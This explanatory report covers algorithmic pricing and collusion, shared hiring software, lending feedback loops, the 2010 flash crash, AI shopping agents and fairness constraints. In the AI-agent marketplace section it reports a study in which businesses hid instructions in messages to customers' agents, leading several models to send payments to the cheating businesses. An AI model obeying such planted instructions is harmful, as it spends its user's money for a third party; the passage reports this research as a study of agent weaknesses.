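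Instacart told the researchers that food brands may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide whom to offer a discount. If two people see a price of $5 and only one gets a $1 coupon, they pay different prices.

Random tests can also hurt shoppers, because retailers use them to learn which prices they can raise. People keep buying essentials such as milk when the price rises, so software that maximises profit would tend to raise the price of essentials for everybody. Instacart says the tests help retailers decide where to cut prices. The tests could lead to higher prices for some goods and lower prices for others, but the study didn't track prices after the tests.

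On 22 December 2025, Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform, though promotions continued. The company admitted that the tests had made some people doubt its prices. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* notes that the FTC had reportedly opened an investigation, and that New York's attorney general asked the company for more information in January 2026.

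### Competition as an omitted value

Competition benefits customers at the seller's expense, so a seller has no reason to design its software to value it. Sellers who agree to keep prices high break the law, but software may learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

Suppose two petrol stations each earn £100 a day at a high price and £60 at a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns £150 a day until its rival responds, after which both earn £60. If the rival takes a week to respond, undercutting brings in an extra £350. If the rival's software responds within an hour, undercutting brings in only about £2 extra, and the station then earns £40 a day less than before. Fast software can therefore keep prices high even though each station acts alone.

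In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple learning algorithms would learn to collude on their own. Two simulated sellers set prices by trial and error, each trying only to maximise its own profit. Their profits reached about 85% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopoly would earn. With four sellers, the figure was 56%. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This suggests that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting. However, they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and a real company could hardly experiment for that long.

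Language models learn faster because their training already covers a good deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4, a model from 2023, set prices. Within 300 rounds, two GPT-4 agents reached prices well above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, but they were still above the competitive level. A company could thus raise prices through the wording of its instructions, which no regulator would recognise as an agreement.

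The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which began using pricing software widely in about 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that adopting the software raised profit margins by 9% on average, but only for stations with competitors nearby. In places with two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted it but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which is consistent with gradual learning. If the software had simply been better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. The study's main weakness is that the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how the stations set prices.

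### RealPage and shared data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, alleging that it used private data from competing landlords to help them all charge more. Software that pools competitors' data can coordinate their prices without first learning to do so by trial and error. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

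Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage can't use competing landlords' private data to calculate current rents, and it can train its models on that data only if the data is at least a year old. It also accepted a court-appointed monitor, but paid no fine and admitted no fault.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers calculated in 2024 that pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected flats about $70 a month on average, while the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim put the figure at about $25. The two economists also found that landlords who used the software cut rents more readily in a downturn, so part of its effect is ordinary adjustment to demand.

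### US rules in late 2026

Congress has not passed a law on personalised pricing, but several states have. The table draws on two legal summaries from National Law Review, *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* and *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections*, and on statements from Consumer Reports.

| State | Main rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Sellers must disclose that an algorithm used personal data to set a price | November 2025 |
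| California | Companies can't use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce others into following its prices | January 2026 |
| Maryland | Food retailers and delivery services can't use personal data to charge individuals more | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services can't personalise prices, with exceptions such as loyalty discounts | July 2027 |
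| New Jersey (rent) | Landlords can't pay for software that uses competitors' private data to recommend rents | July 2027 |
| New Jersey (groceries) | Sellers can't vary prices using personal data | August 2027 |

New York's legislature passed a much broader ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026. Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it after the summer, according to Bronx Times' *Governor Hochul*. In November the New York City Council passed its own ban by 44 votes to 5, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*.

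New Jersey shoppers will be able to sue, and Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts First-In-The-Nation Private Right Of Action For Surveillance Pricing* says no other state allows this. In Maryland only the attorney general can sue, and companies first get 45 days to fix the problem. Consumer Reports complains that Maryland's law sets no standard price. A shop could list an item at $10, use personal data to give most customers $2 off, and say it had only offered discounts, although the remaining customers would pay 25% more than those who got the discount.

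Laws restricting the use of personal data in pricing wouldn't have stopped Instacart's tests if the company really did assign prices at random. Rules against shared software or shared private data don't cover sellers whose separate algorithms learn from public prices, as the German petrol stations' software may have done.

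## Simulations and market episodes that bear on long-term stability

Markets get through shocks partly because of things that look wasteful in ordinary times, such as idle drivers, cash that earns little interest, and ten firms doing the same job in ten different ways. Software that maximises this month's revenue will tend to cut them. It could also make a market fragile by giving many firms the same blind spots, wearing down the pool of people and products that later decisions depend on, or reacting to other software faster than anyone can intervene. Most of the evidence for these dangers comes from models and simulations. The best-documented real case is the US stock market's flash crash of May 2010, which lasted about 20 minutes.

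Firms also have too little reason to prevent failures, because they bear only part of the cost. Suppose ten firms can each save £1 million a year by switching to the same software supplier. The supplier fails about once in 20 years, and each failure costs every firm £10 million and their customers £300 million in total. The expected cost to each firm is £0.5 million a year, so all ten switch. Together they save £10 million a year, but the failures cost firms and customers a combined £20 million a year on average. In about 19 years out of 20, the firms' accounts will show the savings and no losses from a failure.

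### Hiring with a shared algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring if everyone uses it. In the paper's model, two firms take turns in random order to hire one person each from the same applicants. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under certain conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but both would hire better people if they kept their recruiters.

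Suppose two firms are hiring from the same three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. Each firm's recruiter mistakenly ranks the outstanding applicant last 20% of the time, independently of the other recruiter. The algorithm makes this mistake 10% of the time. The table shows the chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 48% | 48% | 96% |
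| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 54% | 44% | 98% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 45% | 90% |

If firm 2 uses a recruiter, firm 1 can raise its chance of hiring the outstanding applicant from 48% to 54% by switching to the algorithm. If firm 2 uses the algorithm, switching still raises firm 1's chance from 44% to 45%. Firm 2 faces the same choice, so both switch, and each ends up with a 45% chance instead of the 48% it had when both used recruiters. Two separate recruiters both miss the outstanding applicant only 4% of the time, because the second can catch the first one's mistake. When both firms use the same algorithm, neither catches its mistakes.

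In simple hiring examples, monoculture is harmful when the risk is missing an exceptional applicant but helpful when the risk is hiring a hopeless one. To see the second case, suppose two employers each hire one of three applicants, two good and one hopeless, and every ranking has a 10% chance of putting the hopeless one first. If the employers share a ranking, one of them hires the hopeless applicant 10% of the time. If they use separate rankings, either ranking can make the mistake, and the chance rises to 19%.

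The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one, total quality is about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that firms choosing freely in a more general model always achieve at least half of the best possible total. The result assumes that no applicant has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings are biased enough to break the second assumption, there is no limit to the proportion of the best possible total that firms can lose.

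Firms that use the same scores can also end up pursuing the same people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) studies firms that can interview only a limited number of applicants. Suppose four firms can interview one person each, and the four best applicants have a 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% chance of passing. The firms make an average of 0.9 hires in total if they all interview the top applicant, and 3 if each interviews a different one of the four.

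A firm that expects competition will prefer an applicant who offers a 60% chance of success with no rivals to one who offers a 90% chance that it must split with another firm. Firms that think ahead will therefore interview different applicants without anyone coordinating them. Baek and colleagues show that when there are many firms and few interviews, the result is almost as good as a central planner could achieve. But a firm has to know how many rivals are interviewing each applicant, and it may need hundreds of observations to work this out from its own records, although the platform could provide the number directly.

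### Applicants whom every employer rejects

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the first evidence from hiring software in use at many employers. It uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games designed by the company pymetrics, whose algorithms then either recommended them for each position or did not. The study treats a failure to recommend as a rejection, since employers rarely consider such applicants further.

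Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is also more than independent rejections would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against someone for that whole period.

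For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants rejected by every firm was about what chance would predict. But those applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, so some would fail everywhere even if each employer used a different and perfectly fair test. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they can't tell how many of the repeated rejections they found were mistakes.

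The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. To reduce the risk of rejection everywhere to below 0.1%, an applicant would need about 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Combining the data from all employers also hid racial disparities. Black applicants passed 52.5% of the time and white applicants 58.3%, a gap too small to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. But when the researchers examined each position separately, they found that about 11% had a gap against Black applicants large enough to prompt it.

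Firms that buy language models from different suppliers may still reject the same applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates 20 firms that each use a randomly chosen language model to screen the same CVs. About 20% of applicants are rejected by every firm, compared with 0.3% if each firm chose a quarter of applicants at random. Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable, and the simulation doesn't account for how many people each firm can hire.

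Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics exaggerate the danger of employers sharing the same hiring software. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whichever software the employers use, so sharing software changes only which ten. This is a good reply to the claim that shared software creates unemployment, but it is less reassuring over several years. Shared software may reject the same ten people each time, and a long spell without work makes the next employer less likely to interview them.

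Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a shared algorithm can combine many opinions. In their simulations, a single ranking that averaged all the firms' independent estimates produced the best hires. Separate rankings did almost as well, and an ordinary shared ranking did worst. But someone would have to pay for those estimates, and firms often adopt shared software to avoid that cost.

Automated recommendations have improved matching in some real markets. Baek and colleagues cite a field experiment by the economist John Horton, who found that recommending applicants to employers substantially increased the share of vacancies they filled. In the New York school trial by Chiang and colleagues, 16.4% of pupils who received personalised recommendations applied to a recommended programme, while 10.5% of the control group applied to a programme the software would have recommended. No pupil who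 received recommendations was rejected by a recommended programme. The software capped how many pupils it sent to each programme, but only 444 pupils received recommendations, so the trial barely tested whether the cap works at scale.

### How today's decisions change tomorrow's applicants

Repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit record, while defaulting can make it hard to borrow again. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) simulate these effects with American credit scores from 2003. They assume that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The table is calculated from these assumptions and gives the bank's profit as a multiple of what it earns on one repaid loan.

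| Chance of repaying | Average change in score | Bank's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 80% | +30 | 0 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 60% | −15 | −1 |

In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, a bank that maximised profit lent only to applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, although those with a 70% chance would have benefited on average. Adding equity to the bank's objective could therefore help these applicants. But when the bank had to lend to the same share of Black and white applicants, it lent to so many Black applicants who were unlikely to repay that the average credit score of Black applicants fell. Requiring equal lending rates among people who would repay did not have this effect. A designer who adds an omitted value to the objective can thus harm the people it is meant to protect by choosing the wrong measure of it.

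Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, show that feedback can also favour fairness. Suppose an applicant has a 79% chance of repaying, just below the bank's minimum, so the bank would lose 0.05 on the loan on average. If repaying raises the applicant's chance of repaying the next loan to 90%, the bank would earn 0.5 on that one on average, or about 0.4 after allowing for the risk that the applicant defaults on the first. Lending is then more profitable than refusing the applicant both times, which earns nothing.

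Under conditions like these, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a bank can give fairness so little weight that some higher weight would later leave the bank or the disadvantaged group better off, and neither worse off. The argument assumes that borrowers come back to the same bank. In a competitive market, a borrower whose record has improved may go to a rival, in which case the bank that took the risk doesn't benefit. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn against judging such a policy by how accurately the bank predicts repayment. People who default become easier to identify as bad risks, so the bank's accuracy can improve while its customers' finances get worse.

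*FairSense* (2025) describes how this feedback loop can also gradually make a fair lending system unfair to one group. The system initially accepts equal shares of applicants from two groups, but defaults then lower the scores of the group that started with less.

Hiring software has a related weakness, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the best objection to monoculture. If the first few recruiters scroll past a profile, the platform may treat this as evidence against the candidate and stop showing it, so nobody discovers the mistake. A well-known remedy is to give uncertain options a bonus. Suppose the software estimates that one candidate has a 70% chance of doing well, give or take 5 points, and another has a 65% chance, give or take 15. Ranking by the top of each range puts the second candidate first, at 80% against 75%, and the employer learns more about the candidate whose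 prospects were less certain. Shared software can do this as well as separate software can, but competitors may benefit from the result of an experiment that one firm paid for.

Simulations of recommender systems give less consistent results. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), each simulated user picks from the recommended list with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses independently. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) finds that recommendations lead individual shoppers to buy a wider range of products, while total sales concentrate on fewer products. In the Spotify experiment, by contrast, personal recommendations narrowed the range of podcasts each user played and made total listening less concentrated. However, the experiment compared them with lists of popular podcasts, which concentrate listening by design. A claim that recommendations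 narrow a market is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies what they replaced.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 700 points and rebounded within 20 minutes. ThinkAdvisor's *Flash Crash Panel Meets to Review CFTC-SEC Report* (2010) says regulators traced the fall to a single computer-initiated trade worth $4.1 billion. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, produced jointly with the stock market regulator, the SEC, reconstructs how that trade led to the fall.

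A fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. Its software was set to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. This increased the trading volume, so the fund's software sold faster. If volume rises from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, a 9% rule raises sales from 1,800 a minute to 5,400, even if nobody new wants to buy.

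During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange's safety system then paused trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, the panic had spread to individual shares, some of which changed hands for a penny. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) reports that price quotes for 1,665 securities on the New York Stock Exchange arrived 5 to 20 or more seconds late, which meant many computers were reacting to old prices.

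The fund's software is an unusually clear example of an objective that omits something important. It pursued a volume target regardless of price or the market's stability. The five-second pause, a simple constraint, did much to stop the fall. But the crash had more causes than one badly designed program. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day. Economists concluded from trading records that high-frequency traders hadn't started the crash but had made it worse.

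Human traders can do more lasting damage. The Dow fell almost 13% on one day in October 1929, long before computers traded shares, and took until 1954 to regain its earlier peak. Automation has also made ordinary trading cheaper. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's 2003 introduction of automatic price quotes, which began at different times for different shares. For large companies, more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell. But share prices were generally rising at the time, so the study can't show whether the computers would have kept buying in a crash.

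### What financial authorities say about AI

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, also worries about monoculture. Investment Executive quotes its 2024 warning that common models and data could cause "increased correlations in trading, lending and pricing". If many funds' models recommend selling the same shares at once, few buyers remain. The FSB followed in October 2025 with a report on how authorities can monitor AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) says the report focuses particularly on financial companies' reliance on a small number of suppliers.

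In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described a risk that trading software might learn that crises are more profitable for it, and then act in ways that make them more likely. Such software would be meeting its objective, since its designers had asked only for profit. The committee did not say that this had happened.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee put language models through classic tests of whether traders follow the crowd. The models relied on their own information more than people had, which suggests that AI advice could make bubbles less common. But the same models could be led to follow the crowd when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit.

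By 2026 the authorities' concerns had broadened. In late August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) reports that he called the most advanced AI one of the most pressing emerging risks to the financial system. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), the letter also warned about growing leverage (investment with borrowed money). Regulators also worry about AI companies' share prices and cyber-attacks. Any of these could contribute to a crash even if no AI system traded a share, so the warnings shouldn't count as evidence against automated trading in particular.

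FSB (2026) reports that members at a June discussion of the financial system were especially concerned about several shocks arriving together. That month the FSB also consulted on how financial institutions should adopt AI, and it has since settled on 12 non-binding sound practices.

### Markets run by AI agents

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which AI agents represent both buyers and sellers. The customers' agents search for a business, exchange messages with its agent and pay. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search was easy, but did worse when they had more options to consider. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

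If real agents behave this way, a restaurant will gain more from answering a second sooner than from improving its food. Businesses would then invest in speed and let quality decline, even though every customer wants quality and every agent has instructions to find it. The simulation didn't run long enough to show this decline, and its models are from 2025.

The Microsoft team also let some businesses cheat, for instance by inventing awards or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts, but hidden instructions led several other models, including GPT-4o, to send payments to the cheating businesses. Monoculture is more dangerous when somebody is looking for a weakness, because an attack that works on one copy of a model will usually work on all of them, whereas a human fraudster has to persuade each victim separately.

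In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues had agents shop on an imitation retail website and randomly varied the position of each product. All the models preferred products in the top row but favoured different columns. Sellers could also gain a good deal of business by slightly changing their product descriptions. People favour the top of a list too, as the Expedia data showed. But when a company updates a popular model, millions of shoppers could change their habits on the same day, and a small seller could lose much of its income through no fault of its own.

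Anthropic tested agents with real goods in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100, and agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, some people had a weaker model. They got worse deals on average than people with the stronger model, but didn't seem to notice. The sums were small, and colleagues selling each other old belongings may bargain more gently than strangers.

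In simulated negotiations in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), stronger agents got better deals, and some agents spent more than their budget. If better agents cost more, people with less money could end up paying higher prices for the same goods. People already differ in how well they bargain, so a cheap agent might still help someone who bargains badly. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to compare each person's deals with those the same person would have got alone.

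### Short records and slow changes

A small error in a simulation's assumptions can become a large one over decades. Suppose software discourages some women from applying for a certain kind of job, and the number who apply falls by 1% a year. After 20 years, it will be 82% of what it was at the start. If the true rate of decline is 3% a year, it will be only 54%. It would be hard to tell 1% from 3% in a one-year trial. Liu and colleagues modelled a single round of lending partly because, over longer periods, changes in the wider economy might matter more than the bank's decisions. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026), which simulates how keyword screening rejects qualified applicants, states that it demonstrates a mechanism and does not measure its economic size.

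A decade without a crash is weak evidence that a market is stable. If a certain kind of crash happens once every 20 years on average, there is a 60% chance of seeing none in a given decade. If it happens once every 50 years, the chance is 82%, so a decade without one does little to distinguish the two cases. Waiting longer may not help much, because the software and the rules keep changing. US exchanges introduced new limits on sudden price movements after May 2010, so later trading can't show how the old system would have performed.

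Researchers can learn more from small failures, which happen often enough to be counted. Exchanges record each time they pause trading, and dispatch companies know how long their service takes to recover after a storm or an outage. If these failures were more common in markets that adopted similar software early than in markets that adopted it later or used more varied software, that would be much better evidence of long-term fragility than another simulation.

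## Trials of putting the omitted value back

Designers can protect an omitted value by giving it a weight in the objective, by adding a constraint, or by leaving the objective alone and letting the people affected contest the system's decisions. LinkedIn made its searches for job candidates reflect the gender balance of the people who qualified, and lost no measurable business. Seattle set minimum pay for each delivery, but couriers who had relied on the work earned no more per month, because tips fell and each courier got fewer deliveries. The results may differ because LinkedIn controls its own rankings, while couriers' income also depends on customers and on how many other people decide to deliver.

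### A weight or a guarantee

In the ten-trip example, where driver A completes 95% of trips and driver B 90%, guaranteeing B three trips lowered expected completions by 1.6%, from 9.5 to 9.35. A penalty for inequality had a less predictable effect, because B's share of trips jumped from zero to half.

A curved objective avoids the jump by counting each further trip to the same driver slightly less. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, examine how to choose an objective that balances the two aims. One curved objective adds up, over all the drivers,

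(expected completed trips)^(1 − α)

When α is 0, this is the ordinary total. When α is only 0.05, the best split is seven trips for A and three for B, the same as under the guarantee.

The two methods come apart when conditions change. The table shows what happens if B's completion rate falls to 80%.

| | Guarantee of three trips | Curved objective (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| B completes 90% | B gets 3 trips; 1.6% fewer completions | B gets 3 trips; 1.6% fewer completions |
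| B completes 80% | B gets 3 trips; 4.7% fewer completions | B gets 1 trip; 1.6% fewer completions |

The guarantee preserves B's three trips at three times the cost, while the curved objective holds the cost steady but removes two of the trips. A guarantee is therefore better for values with a clear minimum, such as a basic income from the work, and for rights, which people expect to hold even when they become expensive. A weight makes more sense for values such as variety in a feed, where more is better but no particular amount is essential.

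A right to contest decisions lets people correct bad data, but it doesn't let them add a missing value to the objective unless the reviewer has the authority to change the rule. Suppose a fault in the app made passengers cancel five of B's last hundred trips. If B gets the record corrected, B's rate rises to 95% and the two drivers tie. If the record is accurate, B's appeal will fail because the software did what the company wanted.

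### The price of fairness

In 2011 Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the "price of fairness", the share of the largest possible total benefit that a fair solution gives up. They calculated how large this share could get under two definitions of fairness. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Proportional fairness picks the allocation where any change would bring total percentage losses at least as large as the total percentage gains.

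Suppose a minibus runs for ten hours. In each hour it can serve either nine people in town or one person in a distant village.

| | Hours in town | Hours for the village | Total hours of service received | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0% |
| Proportional fairness | 9 | 1 | 82 | 9% |
| Max-min fairness | 5 | 5 | 50 | 44% |

Under proportional fairness, moving the villager's only hour to the town would give nine people 11% more each, or 100% in total, while the villager would lose 100%. The gains don't exceed the losses, so the villager keeps the hour.

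For n people who could each gain equally if the planner served only them, the bounds are

proportional fairness: price ≤ 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

max-min fairness: price ≤ 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

The price of fairness, meaning the share of total utility lost by requiring a fair allocation, is at most 8.6% for two people under proportional fairness and 11.1% under max-min fairness. These limits rise to 47% and 67% for ten people, and to 81% and 96% for a hundred. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) refines the proportional fairness bound to give the exact worst case for any number of people, including people who could gain different amounts.

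These bounds show that fairness can greatly reduce the total benefit in a large group, but they describe the worst case. The minibus serves ten people, and its losses of 9% and 44% are well below the limits of 47% and 67%. The loss under max-min fairness is still large because each hour for the villager takes an hour from each of the nine other people. The two drivers are nearly interchangeable, and both definitions of fairness would give each of them five trips, with a loss of only 2.6%. Fairness will usually reduce the total benefit only slightly when the people competing for something are about equally good at it, as they often are near the top of a ranking.

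The calculated loss also counts everyone's benefit equally. If the villager has no other transport, an hour of service may matter more than nine times as much in the village as in town. Sending the minibus there would then increase welfare, even though it is calculated as a loss.

### Representative rankings at LinkedIn

When recruiters search LinkedIn for candidates, its software ranks them by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe how the company added a gender constraint to this ranking. If 40% of the people who match a search are women, at least four of the first ten results must be women, at least eight of the first 20, and so on, with fractions rounded down.

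The software fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to the best remaining candidate from that group. Otherwise it goes to the best remaining candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

In the earlier example, sorting six job applicants by relevance put all three men on top. If half of the places should go to women, the rule produces a list that alternates between men and women, starting with a man. Women's average exposure rises from 0.39 to 0.47 and men's falls from 0.71 to 0.63. The list satisfies the rule at every length, but women still get 25% less exposure because a man comes first in every pair.

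LinkedIn tested the rule for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, randomly assigning half of them to the new ranking. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively each changed by no more than about 1%, which could easily be due to chance. LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all its recruiters.

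This is good evidence that a constraint can improve a ranking's gender balance with very little harm to the business. It is weaker evidence that women benefited. The published results cover messages rather than hires and don't separate messages to women from messages to men, so recruiters who preferred men could have scrolled past the women without it showing in the results.

The target also depends on the recruiter's search. If a recruiter searches only for people with ten years of unbroken experience, the results may exclude many women who took time off to raise children, and a ranking that matches the share of women among the remaining candidates will reproduce that exclusion. Geyik and colleagues could have set the target at women's share of all candidates, but that would ignore qualifications. An algorithm can't determine which target is fairer, and theirs works with whichever one the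 company chooses.

### Fair dispatch over time

Dispatch software can be fair while losing fewer completed trips if it doesn't have to be fair in every batch. Suppose driver A completes 95% of trips in the morning and 90% in the evening, driver B does the reverse, and each period is one batch of ten trips. Splitting both batches evenly produces 18.5 expected completions. Giving A the whole morning and B the whole evening produces 19, or 9.5 for each driver. A rule requiring fairness within each batch would forbid the second arrangement.

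In *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019) propose that, over time, drivers should earn in proportion to the hours they make themselves available. The paper uses job records from a large taxi company. In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in On-Demand Ridesourcing*, Lesmana, Zhang and Bei (2019) analyse which combinations of total value and fairness among drivers are possible, and give a method for moving between them by reassigning trips.

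Both papers test their methods on records of past trips, which don't include drivers' reactions to those methods. In a real market, a promise of equal hourly earnings might attract drivers who log in at quiet times and wait for their share. The platform would then have to limit who can log in or accept lower earnings for everyone.

### School recommendations in New York

Pupils in New York apply to high school by ranking programmes from a list of more than 900, and a central algorithm assigns the places. In their school trial, Chiang and colleagues combined a constraint with a curved objective to recommend programmes to pupils whose middle schools rarely sent anyone to high-performing schools.

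The city tells some pupils that they have at least a 99% chance of a place at a particular programme, but this stops being true if too many others apply on the same advice. The researchers' constraint was that at least 95% of these pupils would still get in, even if 40% of those who received recommendations followed them. The researchers simulated the previous year's admissions to find how many pupils they could recommend each programme to within this limit.

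They shared out the recommendations by maximising the sum of the square roots of the number each pupil received, a curved objective with α at 0.5. Suppose one pupil could use any of four recommendations and another could use only one of them. Giving all four to the first pupil scores √4, or 2, while giving three to the first and one to the second scores √3 + √1, or about 2.73.

The table shows simulated results if 20% of pupils follow the advice, with a looser target of 80% admission.

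| | Recommendations sent | Success rate of applications to recommended programmes | Pupils placed in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 26,325 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Limits only | 16,175 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Limits and square roots | 16,175 | 89% | 1,744 |

The combined method placed the most pupils while sending far fewer recommendations than the version without limits. It also helped pupils with the fewest options most. The success rate rose from 52% without limits to 76% for pupils with only one suitable programme, and from 91% to 96% for those with five or more. In this simulation, fairness did not reduce the number of pupils placed, because spreading the recommendations also avoided wasting them.

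In the live trial, 5.6% of pupils who received recommendations got a place at a recommended programme. In the control group, 3.3% got a place at a programme the software would have recommended to them. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The trial included only 15 of the 56 programmes in the simulations and none in the Bronx, where the simulations had suggested that the square roots would help isolated pupils most. The trial therefore supports the recommendations more than the method for sharing them out fairly.

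Limits based on old data can also be wrong. When the researchers recalculated them using the next year's applications, the safe number of recommendations fell to zero at four of the 15 programmes. The researchers estimate that if every recipient followed the advice, 873 of the 4,982 eligible pupils could get places at the 15 programmes, compared with 42 who did that year. Even advice based on perfect data can't create places, so some of the 873 would displace applicants whose chances had been lower to begin with.

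### Pay floors in New York and Seattle

In February 2019 New York City imposed a constraint on ride-hailing platforms, a pay floor for each trip that accounts for drivers' waiting time. The formula divides payments for distance and time by the share of drivers' working time spent with passengers, which was then 58%. Platforms had to pay drivers at least about $23 for a 7.5-mile trip lasting half an hour. If the share had fallen to 50%, the minimum for the same trip would have risen to about $26.70.

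The pay floor gave Uber and Lyft a reason to keep drivers busy, and they later restricted when drivers could log in. Drivers who could log in spent less time waiting, but the others couldn't work. A pay floor can thus raise pay by limiting who receives it, much as an ordinary minimum wage can.

Higher pay may also raise fares or lead a platform to leave, as Binns and colleagues acknowledge in their study of British Uber drivers. *Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) cites an estimate from New York that trips on a route fell by 0.68% for each 1% rise in price. At that rate, a 10% rise would cut trips by about 7% but increase passengers' total spending by about 2.5%. Drivers as a group could earn more, but each driver would gain only if few new drivers joined.

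Seattle introduced minimum pay for app deliveries in January 2024. Apps had to pay at least $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile, or $5 if that was more, so a four-mile delivery that took 20 minutes had to pay $11.76 before tips. The city had set the rates high enough to allow for some unpaid waiting, but apps didn't have to pay more per delivery if couriers waited longer.

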